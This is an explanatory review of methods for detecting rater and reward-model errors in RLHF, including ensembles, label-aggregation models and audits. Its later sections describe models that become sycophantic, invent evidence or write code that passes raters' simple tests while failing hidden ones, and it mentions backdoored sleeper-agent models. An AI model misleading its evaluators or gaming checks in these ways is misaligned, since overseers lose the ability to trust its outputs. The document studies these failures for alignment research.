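*RewardUQ* compared the Bayesian method with dropout and two kinds of ensemble. The researchers trained reward models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. They rewarded a method for confident predictions that matched the benchmark's labels and penalised it for confident predictions that didn't. The Bayesian method did best in most settings but lost to an ensemble on one of the datasets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method, so a developer disappointed with one method may do better to change the starting model.

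### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

Early work on ensembles tested whether they could prevent overoptimization, where a language model's scores keep rising while its answers get worse. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. For the response with scores from −0.5 to 4.0, the average is 2.0, the lowest score is −0.5, and the average minus 0.5 times the variance is 0.65.

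The researchers generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Choosing by combined score improved the final answers by up to about 30% compared with using one reward model. When they reversed 25% of the training labels, the gain rose to about 75%. The two cautious rules prevented overoptimization in both cases, but the plain average did not when labels were reversed.

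The labels in this experiment came from a larger reward model, which also judged the final answers. The reversed labels were chosen at random, so their errors were independent. The experiment shows that ensembles can withstand a lot of random noise, but it didn't include misconceptions that human raters might share.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

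Ensembles were more useful when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. In a summarization task, answers picked by a single reward model beat the original language model's answers 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five separate runs. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences decided which answer won, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' flaws.

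Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for flaws that the whole ensemble shared. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the language model's responses were lists. In one task, summaries doubled in length, and in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, the model learned to write short summaries that left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave high scores to responses with these flaws, so disagreement between members did not reveal them.

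Ensembles can therefore miss even inputs that are far from the training data, because all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers suggest trying methods that explicitly measure the shift away from the training data. Mahalanobis distance is one such measure, but it might not have flagged individual lists, because lists already made up 8% of the responses in the dataset and the change was in how often they appeared.

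### Newer results on ensembles

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this failure by splitting each reward model's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. If these parts are independent and have variances V_shared and V_own, an ensemble of J reward models has

error variance of the average score = V_shared + V_own / J

expected disagreement = V_own · (J − 1) / J

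If four reward models have V_shared = 0.9 and V_own = 0.1, their disagreement is only 0.075, but the error variance of their average is 0.925. If four others have V_shared = 0 and V_own = 1, their disagreement is 0.75, but the error variance of their average is only 0.25. A developer who trusted the ensemble with less disagreement would pick the one with nearly four times the error variance.

Adding more members reduces only the second part of the error. In one of the paper's experiments, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. But the researchers measured the models' errors against another reward model, and mistakes in that reference look like errors that all four share, so the true number could be higher.

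Another experiment used school mathematics problems, whose answers could be checked exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems. Ensembles of five did slightly better than single reward models and overrated their chosen answers less, but none of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat averaging.

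Outside mathematics, the researchers had no reliable reference. On open-ended prompts, their two reference models' scores had a correlation of −0.21, so the ensemble's apparent mistakes depended on which reference model the researchers used.

Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Using that uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving suspected the cause was their reward models' shared pretraining. The later results are consistent with that explanation.

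Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one reward model instead of an ensemble to predict a range for each score. They adjust the ranges using examples held out from training. To get 90% coverage with 999 such examples, they find how wide each example's range must be to include its recorded score, sort these widths, and use the 900th smallest. They measure width in steps of the predicted distribution, so the range is wider for some responses than for others. They report better calibration and less reward hacking on three datasets.

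This procedure guarantees that at least 90% of new scores will fall inside their ranges, provided that the new cases resemble the held-out ones. Responses unlike anything in the dataset break that condition, so the guarantee is least reliable for the cases that out-of-distribution detection is meant to find. The guarantee also concerns the scores raters give, even when those scores are wrong. If raters gave a high score to a response with the wrong dose, a narrow range around that score could still satisfy it.

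### When the base model and the reward model conflict

Reward models that learned from the same labels may make the same mistakes, so *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for disagreement between the reward model and the base model, the language model that it will help to train. If the reward model gives a high score to a response that the base model would rarely write, one of them may have learned something that the other hasn't. But the researchers argue that strong conflicts often reveal shared ignorance, where neither model has learned enough, and that developers should ask for outside feedback on such cases.

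For each prompt x, the method samples several responses from the base model and calculates a conflict score for each response y:

PACS(x, y) = | (r(x, y) − μ_r) / σ_r − (log π(y | x) − μ_π) / σ_π |

Here r is the reward model's score and π(y | x) is the probability that the base model assigns to the response. The means μ and standard deviations σ come from the sampled responses and put the two quantities on the same scale. If a response's reward is two standard deviations above average and its log-probability is two below, its PACS (Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score) is 4.

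A second measure, which the paper calls Kendall-Tau distance, compares how the two models rank the responses:

K-T(x) = (C − D) / (N(N − 1) / 2)

N is the number of responses, C is the number of pairs that the two models rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite order. Despite the name, a higher value means more agreement. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so if the models rank 10 in the same order and 18 in opposite order, the value is −0.29. The method selects a prompt if its K-T value is below one threshold and its average PACS is above another. It collects feedback on the selected responses, updates the reward model, and then trains the language model.

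Liu and colleagues tested this on safety and helpfulness. For safety, they trained the base model on seven categories of harm and a smaller reward model on eight, with one category in common. Neither set included environmental damage. When a prompt asked how to secretly dispose of toxic chemicals, the reward model wrongly gave a high score to a response that helped. The base model gave that response a low probability, and the conflict between the two exposed the mistake.

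The highest PACS threshold in each task gave the best results:

| Method | Safety score (lower is better) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Feedback on random cases | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Feedback on high-conflict cases | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Choosing cases by conflict helped, since the comparison used the same number of random cases. The researchers also credit better targeting for the improvement they saw as they raised the threshold and collected less feedback. But in the safety task, random selection also improved, from 2.27 to −0.64, as the number of cases fell, which targeting can't explain. Something else about training on fewer cases must have made a large difference.

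The "human" feedback came from stronger reward models in these runs and from GPT-4o in others, which gave similar results. The experiments therefore test whether conflict helps repair a reward model when a better judge is available, not whether it finds the cases that people judge badly. The main results compare trained models, so they don't give the flags' precision or recall.

The formula also has a weakness with long responses. A response's log-probability is a sum over its words, so long responses usually have lower values. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, many of them will look like conflicts, whether or not they contain a mistake. This could help reveal a length bias, but checking those answers would take expert time that a developer might want for other errors.

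Liu and colleagues consider agreement low-risk because they assume that the base model is strong. This assumption can fail for the medicine answer. The base model may give it a high probability because its wording is fluent and conventional, and the reward may also be high because raters approved of similar answers. The method would then detect no conflict and would not flag the answer for someone to check the dose.

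### Predicting rater error directly

A more direct approach is to train a model on raters' mistakes. Experts audit a set of labels and mark each one right or wrong, and the developer trains a classifier to predict the mark from features of the task. These might include the subject, the length of the responses, and whether they contain a dose or a legal citation. The model's internal activations can serve as features too. The classifier then estimates the chance of a rater error on each unaudited item.

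A simple classifier adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ. If the starting total is −3, the predicted error rate is about 5%. If mentioning a dose adds 2.5 and exceeding 300 words adds 0.8, a long answer that mentions a dose gets σ(0.3), or about 57%. The classifier would flag the medicine answer because raters often misjudged such answers in the audit, not because it detected that the dose is wrong.

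The number of errors in the audit limits what the classifier can learn. If 5% of labels are wrong, a random audit of 1,000 items yields about 50 errors, spread across subjects. Stratified sampling can yield more, but only from regions where the developer already suspects errors.

Precision is also hard to achieve when errors are rare. If raters are unreliable on 1% of items, and a classifier flags 80% of those items and 5% of the others, only about 14% of its flags are correct. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses a detector for such hard cases in theory. Its method needs a number of queries proportional to 1/(ατ), where α is the share of hard cases and τ is the share of them that the detector catches, so halving either one doubles the number of queries.

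It is unclear whether a classifier trained on one subject would work on another. Raters who miss wrong doses in medical answers might also miss wrong deadlines in legal ones, because both are precise claims they can't check. Or the classifier might have learned only that medical words predict errors. Neither the ensemble studies, nor *RewardUQ*, nor Liu and colleagues trained a predictor of human raters' errors and tested it on a new subject.

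A developer can test this by leaving a whole subject out of the classifier's training. If the audit covers medicine, law and programming, the developer can train the classifier on medicine and law, then check how well it predicts raters' errors in programming. Testing on randomly chosen items from all three would be easier, but it would only show whether the classifier works on subjects it was trained on.

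Out-of-distribution detection is better suited here to checking the classifier's estimates. The developer can measure an item's distance from the audited items instead of from the reward model's training data. If the distance is large, the classifier's estimate for that item is a guess, and the next audit should include more items like it.

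## Why does agreement not reveal a mistake that raters share?

Comparing raters with one another works well for finding mistakes that only some of them make. But when most raters make the same mistake, their votes can look just like the votes on an easy question.

Suppose three raters label 1,000 comparisons. On 900 ordinary comparisons, each rater picks the worse response 10% of the time. The other 100 are misleading, like the tidy medicine answer with the wrong dose, and each rater picks the worse response 90% of the time. Within each group, the raters err independently. The chance that the three raters disagree is 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27% in both groups, because swapping 0.9 and 0.1 doesn't change the result.

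| | Ordinary | Misleading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Split votes | 243 | 27 | 270 |
| Majority wrong | 25 | 97 | 122 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 73 | 74 |

Discarding the 270 splits leaves 74 errors among 730 labels. This removes more than a quarter of the data but lowers the error rate only from 12% to 10%, and nearly all the remaining errors are on misleading items. Each rater errs on 18% of comparisons overall. If raters erred independently at that rate on every item, discarding the splits would leave about 6 errors among 557 labels, or 1%.

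More raters would help only with the ordinary items. With nine raters, the majority would be wrong on about 101 comparisons, including nearly all of the misleading ones.

The two groups split equally often only because of the numbers in this example. If raters erred on 70% of the misleading items, the votes on 63% of them would split, and disagreement would be a useful flag. If they erred on 97%, only 9% would split, and the misleading items would look more trustworthy than the ordinary ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Correlation* that random errors lower agreement because they don't recur when people repeat the labelling. Systematic errors do recur, and measures of agreement were not designed to detect them.

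### The effective number of raters

Shared mistakes make a panel less informative than its size suggests. Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. The effective number of raters is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey sampling. If one rater's errors have variance v, the average of n raters' errors has variance (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r), because the errors that each pair of raters shares add to the variance. If the raters were independent, the variance would be v/n. So n_eff is the number of independent raters whose average would have the same variance as the panel's.

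In the example, any two raters are both wrong on 9% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²), compared with 0.18² = 3.24% if they erred independently. Dividing the difference by 0.18 × 0.82 gives a correlation r of about 0.39 between their errors. Three raters are worth about 1.7 independent ones, nine are worth 2.2, and 100 are worth 2.5. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6, however many raters the developer hires.

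By coincidence, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured almost the same correlation, 0.391, among nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

Ignoring the correlation between votes makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges compare 100 pairs of responses. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a statistically significant preference (z = 2.03), but a test that counted each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52).

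A developer can't tell from the effective number how often the majority is wrong, as Hossain and colleagues also warn. Our three raters could instead err in pairs, with the first and second wrong on 90 comparisons, the first and third on another 90, and the second and third on another 90. Each rater would still err on 18% of comparisons, r would still be 0.39, and 270 votes would still split. But the three would never all be wrong together, so discarding the split votes would remove every error instead of leaving 74.

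### Why Dawid-Skene gets the raters backwards

The Dawid-Skene model relies on conditional independence, which means that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. This assumption fails in the example because all three votes also depend on whether the comparison is misleading. If one rater is wrong, there is a 50% chance that the comparison is misleading, and the chance that a second rater is also wrong rises from 18% to 50%.

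The votes alone do not show that the raters share a mistake. Suppose the better response comes first half the time in both groups. Then 73% of votes are unanimous, half of them for the first response, and 27% are split. Three independent raters who were right on 90% of all comparisons would produce the same pattern. With enough data, Dawid-Skene would therefore estimate each rater's accuracy at 90%, although it is 82%. It would give each unanimous label a 99.9% probability of being right, which implies one error among the 730 unanimous labels, when there are actually 74.

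Suppose a specialist joins the three raters and is right on 90% of both ordinary and misleading comparisons. Dawid-Skene treats the answer that most raters tend to choose as correct, so on misleading comparisons it counts the specialist as right only 10% of the time. It therefore estimates the specialist's accuracy as 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, and that of the other three as 90%. In fact, the specialist is right 90% of the time and the others 82%. A developer who weighted votes by these estimates would give the least weight to the only rater who usually notices the wrong dose.

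*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that adding judges doesn't necessarily correct a shared mistake. It constructs cases in which every judge is better than chance, yet a method that assumes conditional independence mislabels a constant share of items no matter how many judges there are. This happens because the method treats agreement on a wrong answer as strong evidence for that answer.

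In practice, the damage can be small. Kohli compared Dawid-Skene with a majority vote on four datasets and found that it did slightly worse on two, slightly better on one, and equally well on the other. The largest loss was 1.3 percentage points.

### Shared truth and shared error can look the same

A better algorithm can't solve the problem using only the three raters' votes, because those votes fit 1,000 ordinary comparisons exactly as well as 900 ordinary and 100 misleading ones. Statisticians call the number of shared mistakes non-identifiable in such a case, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it.

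Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result for reward models and other judges that give scores. Each score is the response's true quality q plus the judge's error e. If we raise the quality by some amount h and lower every judge's error by the same amount, the scores don't change:

(q + h) + (e − h) = q + e

Suppose five reward models all give the medicine answer about 2 points. The answer may deserve 2, or it may deserve 0 and all five models overrate it by 2. The scores, and how much they disagree, are the same in both cases. Averaging doesn't help, because the average of five scores that are each 2 points too high is also 2 points too high.

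A shared error does no harm if it raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, since their ranking stays the same. If the error favours some responses, selection makes it worse, because a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of K responses tends to pick one that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that, for bell-shaped errors and ignoring any error common to the whole prompt, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the average score's error. For the four similar reward models in the earlier example, v was 0.925, so the limit is about 1.1 points with two responses and 2.5 points with 32. Even an unlimited number of similar reward models would lower v only to 0.9, which barely changes either limit.

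Outside information can show whether raters agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. If an expert checks 50 of the 730 unanimous labels at random, the developer can expect about five errors, with less than a 1% chance of finding none. If all the comparisons were ordinary, the chance of finding even one would be only 7%. A small audit can therefore reveal that the raters share mistakes, though it doesn't identify the other affected labels. A developer who sends only split votes for review will never find the mistakes in unanimous labels.

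An expert's own mistakes would look like errors that the judges share, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two references. They calculate each judge's apparent errors against both, then measure how the two sets of errors vary together. The references' own mistakes cancel out on average if they are unrelated to each other and to the judges' mistakes. Two doctors who learned the same outdated dose would not meet that condition. The method also needs a lot of data. In a test on school mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers gave a guarantee too loose to be useful, and the researchers estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

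### Asking raters what others will say

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method in which each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect most people to get it wrong. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People who know these figures but aren't sure which situation they are in will predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Only 60% actually do, so "no" gets more votes than predicted, and a method that selects the answer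 that beats its predicted vote will choose it.

Confidence can't replace these predictions, even if everyone reasons perfectly. The researchers prove this by comparing the Philadelphia question with one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their worked example, the votes and confidence are identical:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
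| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. Using it reduced errors by 48% on the state capitals but only 14% on the general knowledge questions, where most predictions were close to an even split, so the method had few chances to overturn the majority.

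For questions with two possible answers, the method provably picks the answer that best fits the available evidence. The proof assumes an unlimited number of people who reason perfectly, who know how the votes would split under each answer, and whose evidence is independent given the correct answer. The last two conditions are hard to meet for preference labels. The researchers note that if the available evidence is misleading, the best-supported answer may be wrong.

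In the 1,000-comparison example, the method would confirm the raters' mistakes. Raters who choose correctly on a misleading item don't know that it is misleading, so they expect others to agree with them. If all raters know the overall error rates, each expects 82% of the others to make the same choice they did. The average predicted vote share for the wrong response is then 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 18%, or about 76%. The wrong response gets 90% of the votes, which is more than predicted, so it is surprisingly popular.

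The result would be different if the dissenters had looked up the dose. Suppose they expect 95% of raters to miss the error, while the other raters expect 95% to agree with them. The wrong response then gets fewer votes than predicted, so the method picks the correct one even though it has only 10% of the votes. This requires some raters who know the right answer and also know that most people don't. The method also needs a fairly large panel to estimate the votes and predictions. Each experiment used 20 to 51 people, far more than usually label a preference pair.

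### Models of dependent raters

Another approach keeps the ordinary votes but drops the assumption of conditional independence. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For each true label y, it sets the probability of a pattern of votes as

P(votes | y) ∝ exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k)

Here J_j is rater j's vote (0 or 1), and the second sum runs over pairs of raters. h_j describes rater j's tendency to vote 1, and W_jk describes how strongly raters j and k tend to vote 1 together. Both can depend on the true label y. If the W values are the same for both true labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between raters. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about the label, and the best rule must also use pairs of votes.

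If two of five raters consult the same website, they may agree with each other more than with anyone else, and such a model can discount their agreement instead of treating their votes as independent. In our example, however, all three raters share the mistake equally. Setting every W to zero already fits their votes perfectly, so the votes alone give no reason to choose a model with shared errors. To find shared errors, the developer must assume something about the form of the dependence or measure it with reference judgements.

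A related approach, which *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation* also analyses, adds a hidden factor that affects all the raters, such as a liking for long answers. *CARE* (2026) estimates such factors from the scores of 11 to 20 language models and looks for links with measurable features such as length, style and readability. But quality also affects all the scores, so such a method needs some assumption to separate quality from a bias that every judge shares. A link with length isn't enough to show that a factor is a bias, because some questions need long answers. CARE was among the methods that did not beat a plain average in Afrin and Shihab's mathematics experiment.

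Hossain and colleagues measure the dependence by comparing judges' votes with trusted labels. One of their filters lowers the rank of a label when the judges who support it often make the same errors. This helps if some labels have more varied support than others. In our example, the same three raters support all 730 unanimous labels, so the filter would rank the 74 wrong ones the same as the rest. The researchers found that the filter worked well for some patterns of shared error but not others, and that no fixed rule they tried was best for all of them. They therefore recommend using trusted labels to choose the rule too. When they tried this on eight other datasets, the procedure selected a plain majority vote every time.

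### Deliberately different judges

It may be easier to recruit a judge who makes different mistakes than to model the mistakes that similar judges share. Suppose we add a fourth judge to the example, keep only the labels on which all four agree, and compare two candidates:

| Fourth judge | Labels kept | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater like the first three | 656 | 66 | 10% |
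| A judge who errs on 20% of both groups | 540 | 15 | 2.7% |

The different judge is less accurate overall, at 80% compared with 82%, and errs twice as often on ordinary comparisons. But it rejects four-fifths of the shared mistakes, while another similar rater rejects only a tenth. The developer also discards about 131 correct labels because the different judge wrongly disputes them.

A new judge helps only if its errors are unrelated to the others', and using judges from different companies doesn't ensure that. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs of models all came from different families. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between models from the same provider, but only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of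 judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on one dataset.

The extra independence didn't always make the verdicts more accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of that dataset, compared with 93.3% for three leading models alone. Small models make many errors, and in a majority vote those errors can outweigh the benefit of the extra independence. A developer might do better to use the small models' votes to flag cases for review.

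There is more reason to expect different mistakes from a judge that uses a different method, such as running code or looking up a dose, than from another model that only reads the response. Even then, the developer can't confirm the difference without reference judgements from outside the panel. In Kohli's comparison of models with people, ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, while the nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5. People may well be more independent than the models, but the reference was the majority vote of 100 people from the same human group, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as the correct answer and could not be detected.

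## How often do raters share mistakes, and does training on their feedback make this worse?

Kohli's figures for people imply a correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.17 between two people's errors, according to the formula for the effective number of raters. But those people were judging whether one sentence follows from another. Unlike preference raters, they weren't judging text from a model trained to win their approval. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that no one has directly measured the correlation between RLHF raters, so the evidence has to come from studies designed to measure something else.

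Most of these studies show an average bias, meaning that some feature of a response makes raters as a group more likely to err. Suppose raters miss 60% of the factual errors in confident text and 20% of those in hesitant text. If they overlook errors independently, three raters will all miss about 22% of the errors in confident text. If they all overlook the same ones, they will all miss 60%. A study that reports only the average can't distinguish these cases. Even if raters err independently, all three are far more likely to miss an error in confident text than one in hesitant text, where they would all miss fewer than 1% of errors.

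### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use simpler or more complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 1,500 responses, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses were. The researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves to get a reference judgement.

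Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive responses and narrower for hesitant ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in hesitant responses than in responses written in the models' normal style, although the researchers found fewer in the hesitant ones.

Carelessness probably isn't the explanation, because in a related experiment in the same paper, raters scored an answer to the wrong prompt below a proper answer more than 97% of the time. They also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of quality and let it influence their other judgements. The researchers also found that refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, and that factual errors lowered it much less.

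Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this is weaker evidence of bias because good answers may also sound more assertive. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they made their reference judgements, which they describe as a useful estimate but not strictly unbiased. Raters' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa, compared with 0.94 on refusals. The study establishes an average bias, but neither agreement figure measures whether raters tended to miss the same errors.

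### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, labelled features of the responses in Anthropic's 2022 preference data and estimated how each feature affected which response raters chose. Raters were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a user's misconception to one that corrected it, and reward models sometimes gave the endorsing response a higher score.

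Selecting responses with a reward model strengthens this tendency. The researchers generated 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. These responses were consistently more sycophantic than those chosen by a reward model adjusted to avoid sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the earlier claim. It took into account whether the user's claim was valid when re-examining Anthropic's data and two other datasets, one of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, as it would be when a user correctly names Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania.

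These are also average effects, and a preference for agreement doesn't always produce shared errors. In Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, the person who chose the response had also taken part in the conversation. Two people with opposite beliefs would reward opposite answers, and comparing their votes would show the disagreement. Raters share the error only if they hold the same misconception or reward agreement with any view stated in the prompt.

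### Accepting answers that are mostly right

Raters could also share mistakes by applying the same faulty rule. Many datasets of summaries have one human label per summary, which records whether the source document supports it. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked in *Averaging Bias* whether raters follow this rule or accept a summary when most of it is right.

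Five open language models judged every sentence in four datasets, and their judgements were combined into two scores. The strict score is the lowest sentence score, so a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence gets 0. The lenient score is the average, which is 0.67 for the same summary. In two datasets, the human labels followed the lenient score more closely than the strict score for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five.

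The researchers also looked for summaries that people had called faithful even though each of the five models flagged at least one sentence as unsupported. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the dataset. A reviewer read up to 25 of them per dataset and confirmed that 61 of the 78 sentences flagged by all five models were unsupported. Some were clear factual errors, and others were leftover text from news websites.

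The human labels are evidently too lenient, but averaging may not be the reason. A rater who applied the strict rule but overlooked half of all unsupported sentences would accept 50% of summaries with one such sentence and 12.5% of those with three, so their labels would also tend to follow the average. The difference matters because raters who accept anything mostly right will approve the same flawed summary, while raters who overlook different sentences will sometimes disagree. The study collected one label per summary, so its data can't distinguish these explanations, and it doesn't measure correlation between raters.

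### Training a model to win approval

All these biases existed before anyone trained a model on the labels. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the training itself makes a model's mistakes harder to spot.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In APPS, the model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. The models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, were small even at the time of the study.

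For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they simulated the reward. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, and the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

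People gave all the final verdicts. For the reading task, the researchers recruited 35 experienced readers from the freelance platform Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per question. The readers could see the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) long and would have taken roughly 15 minutes to read in full. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged the model's outputs on 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each one.

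| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval after training | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% / 58.5% | 40.8% / 48.2% | 31.3% / 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% / 65.1% | 46.7% / 70.2% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three experiments. The last row counts only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Because these are the same questions, the increases of about 24 points in reading and 18 in programming reflect more convincing mistakes. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance.

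The raters were still trying, so an attention check would have caught almost none of this decline in accuracy. They used their full three minutes on both versions of the reading task, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters became less accurate, depending on the experiment, so the result didn't come from a few easily persuaded people.

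Wen and colleagues then read the outputs to see what had changed. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. In one programming problem, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58% of them, had a clearer structure, and contained a mistake that raters could easily find.

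### Confidence, correlation and probes

Raters were also more confident in their mistakes after training. They more often gave wrong answers 100% confidence in the reading task and 75% in the programming task. The payment scheme for programming discouraged raters from answering "unsure", so these figures aren't reliable probabilities. Still, removing low-confidence labels would have missed many of these errors.

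The study didn't set out to measure shared mistakes, but two of its figures suggest that raters made them. Different raters' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 with each other and at 0.49 with the correct answers. If raters erred independently, their verdicts would be linked only through the correct answers and would correlate with each other at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual correlation was much higher, which implies that raters tended to approve the same wrong programs or reject the same right ones. This makes sense if they all relied on similar simple tests, because a program that fails only on large or unusual inputs would pass them all.

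That calculation is indirect. Wen and colleagues reported the two correlations to show that their simulated reward resembled human judgement, and they may have measured them on different sets of programs. It still comes closer to measuring shared error than anything in the studies of assertiveness, agreement or summaries.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier run on a model's internal activations. Earlier work had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe separated flawed from sound programs almost perfectly (AUC 0.993). A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF, even after the researchers adjusted it. A hidden trigger may leave a trace in the activations that an ordinary mistake does not. A classifier trained on audited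 examples of raters' errors might do better, but this experiment didn't test one.

### How much of the effect came from the setup?

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of task, one level of rater skill, and yes-or-no verdicts. Raters with an hour per question would presumably catch more mistakes, but the researchers note that people who give feedback on chatbots often spend about a minute on it.

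Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem when they examined the code and reran part of the study for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The training program had cut the reading passages to a small fraction of their length. According to GPT-4o, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to settle the question in about 88% of cases. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. Training under these conditions can teach a model to sound right but not to be right more often. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

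The critics first used the general reward model to reproduce the original pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but went back to the shortened passages and again hid the passage from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell during training. The original result therefore depended on more than the shortened passages.

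Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source. They added that many developers shorten texts because of limited computing power, and that nothing in the training explicitly rewarded deception. Both sides agree that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about whether this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

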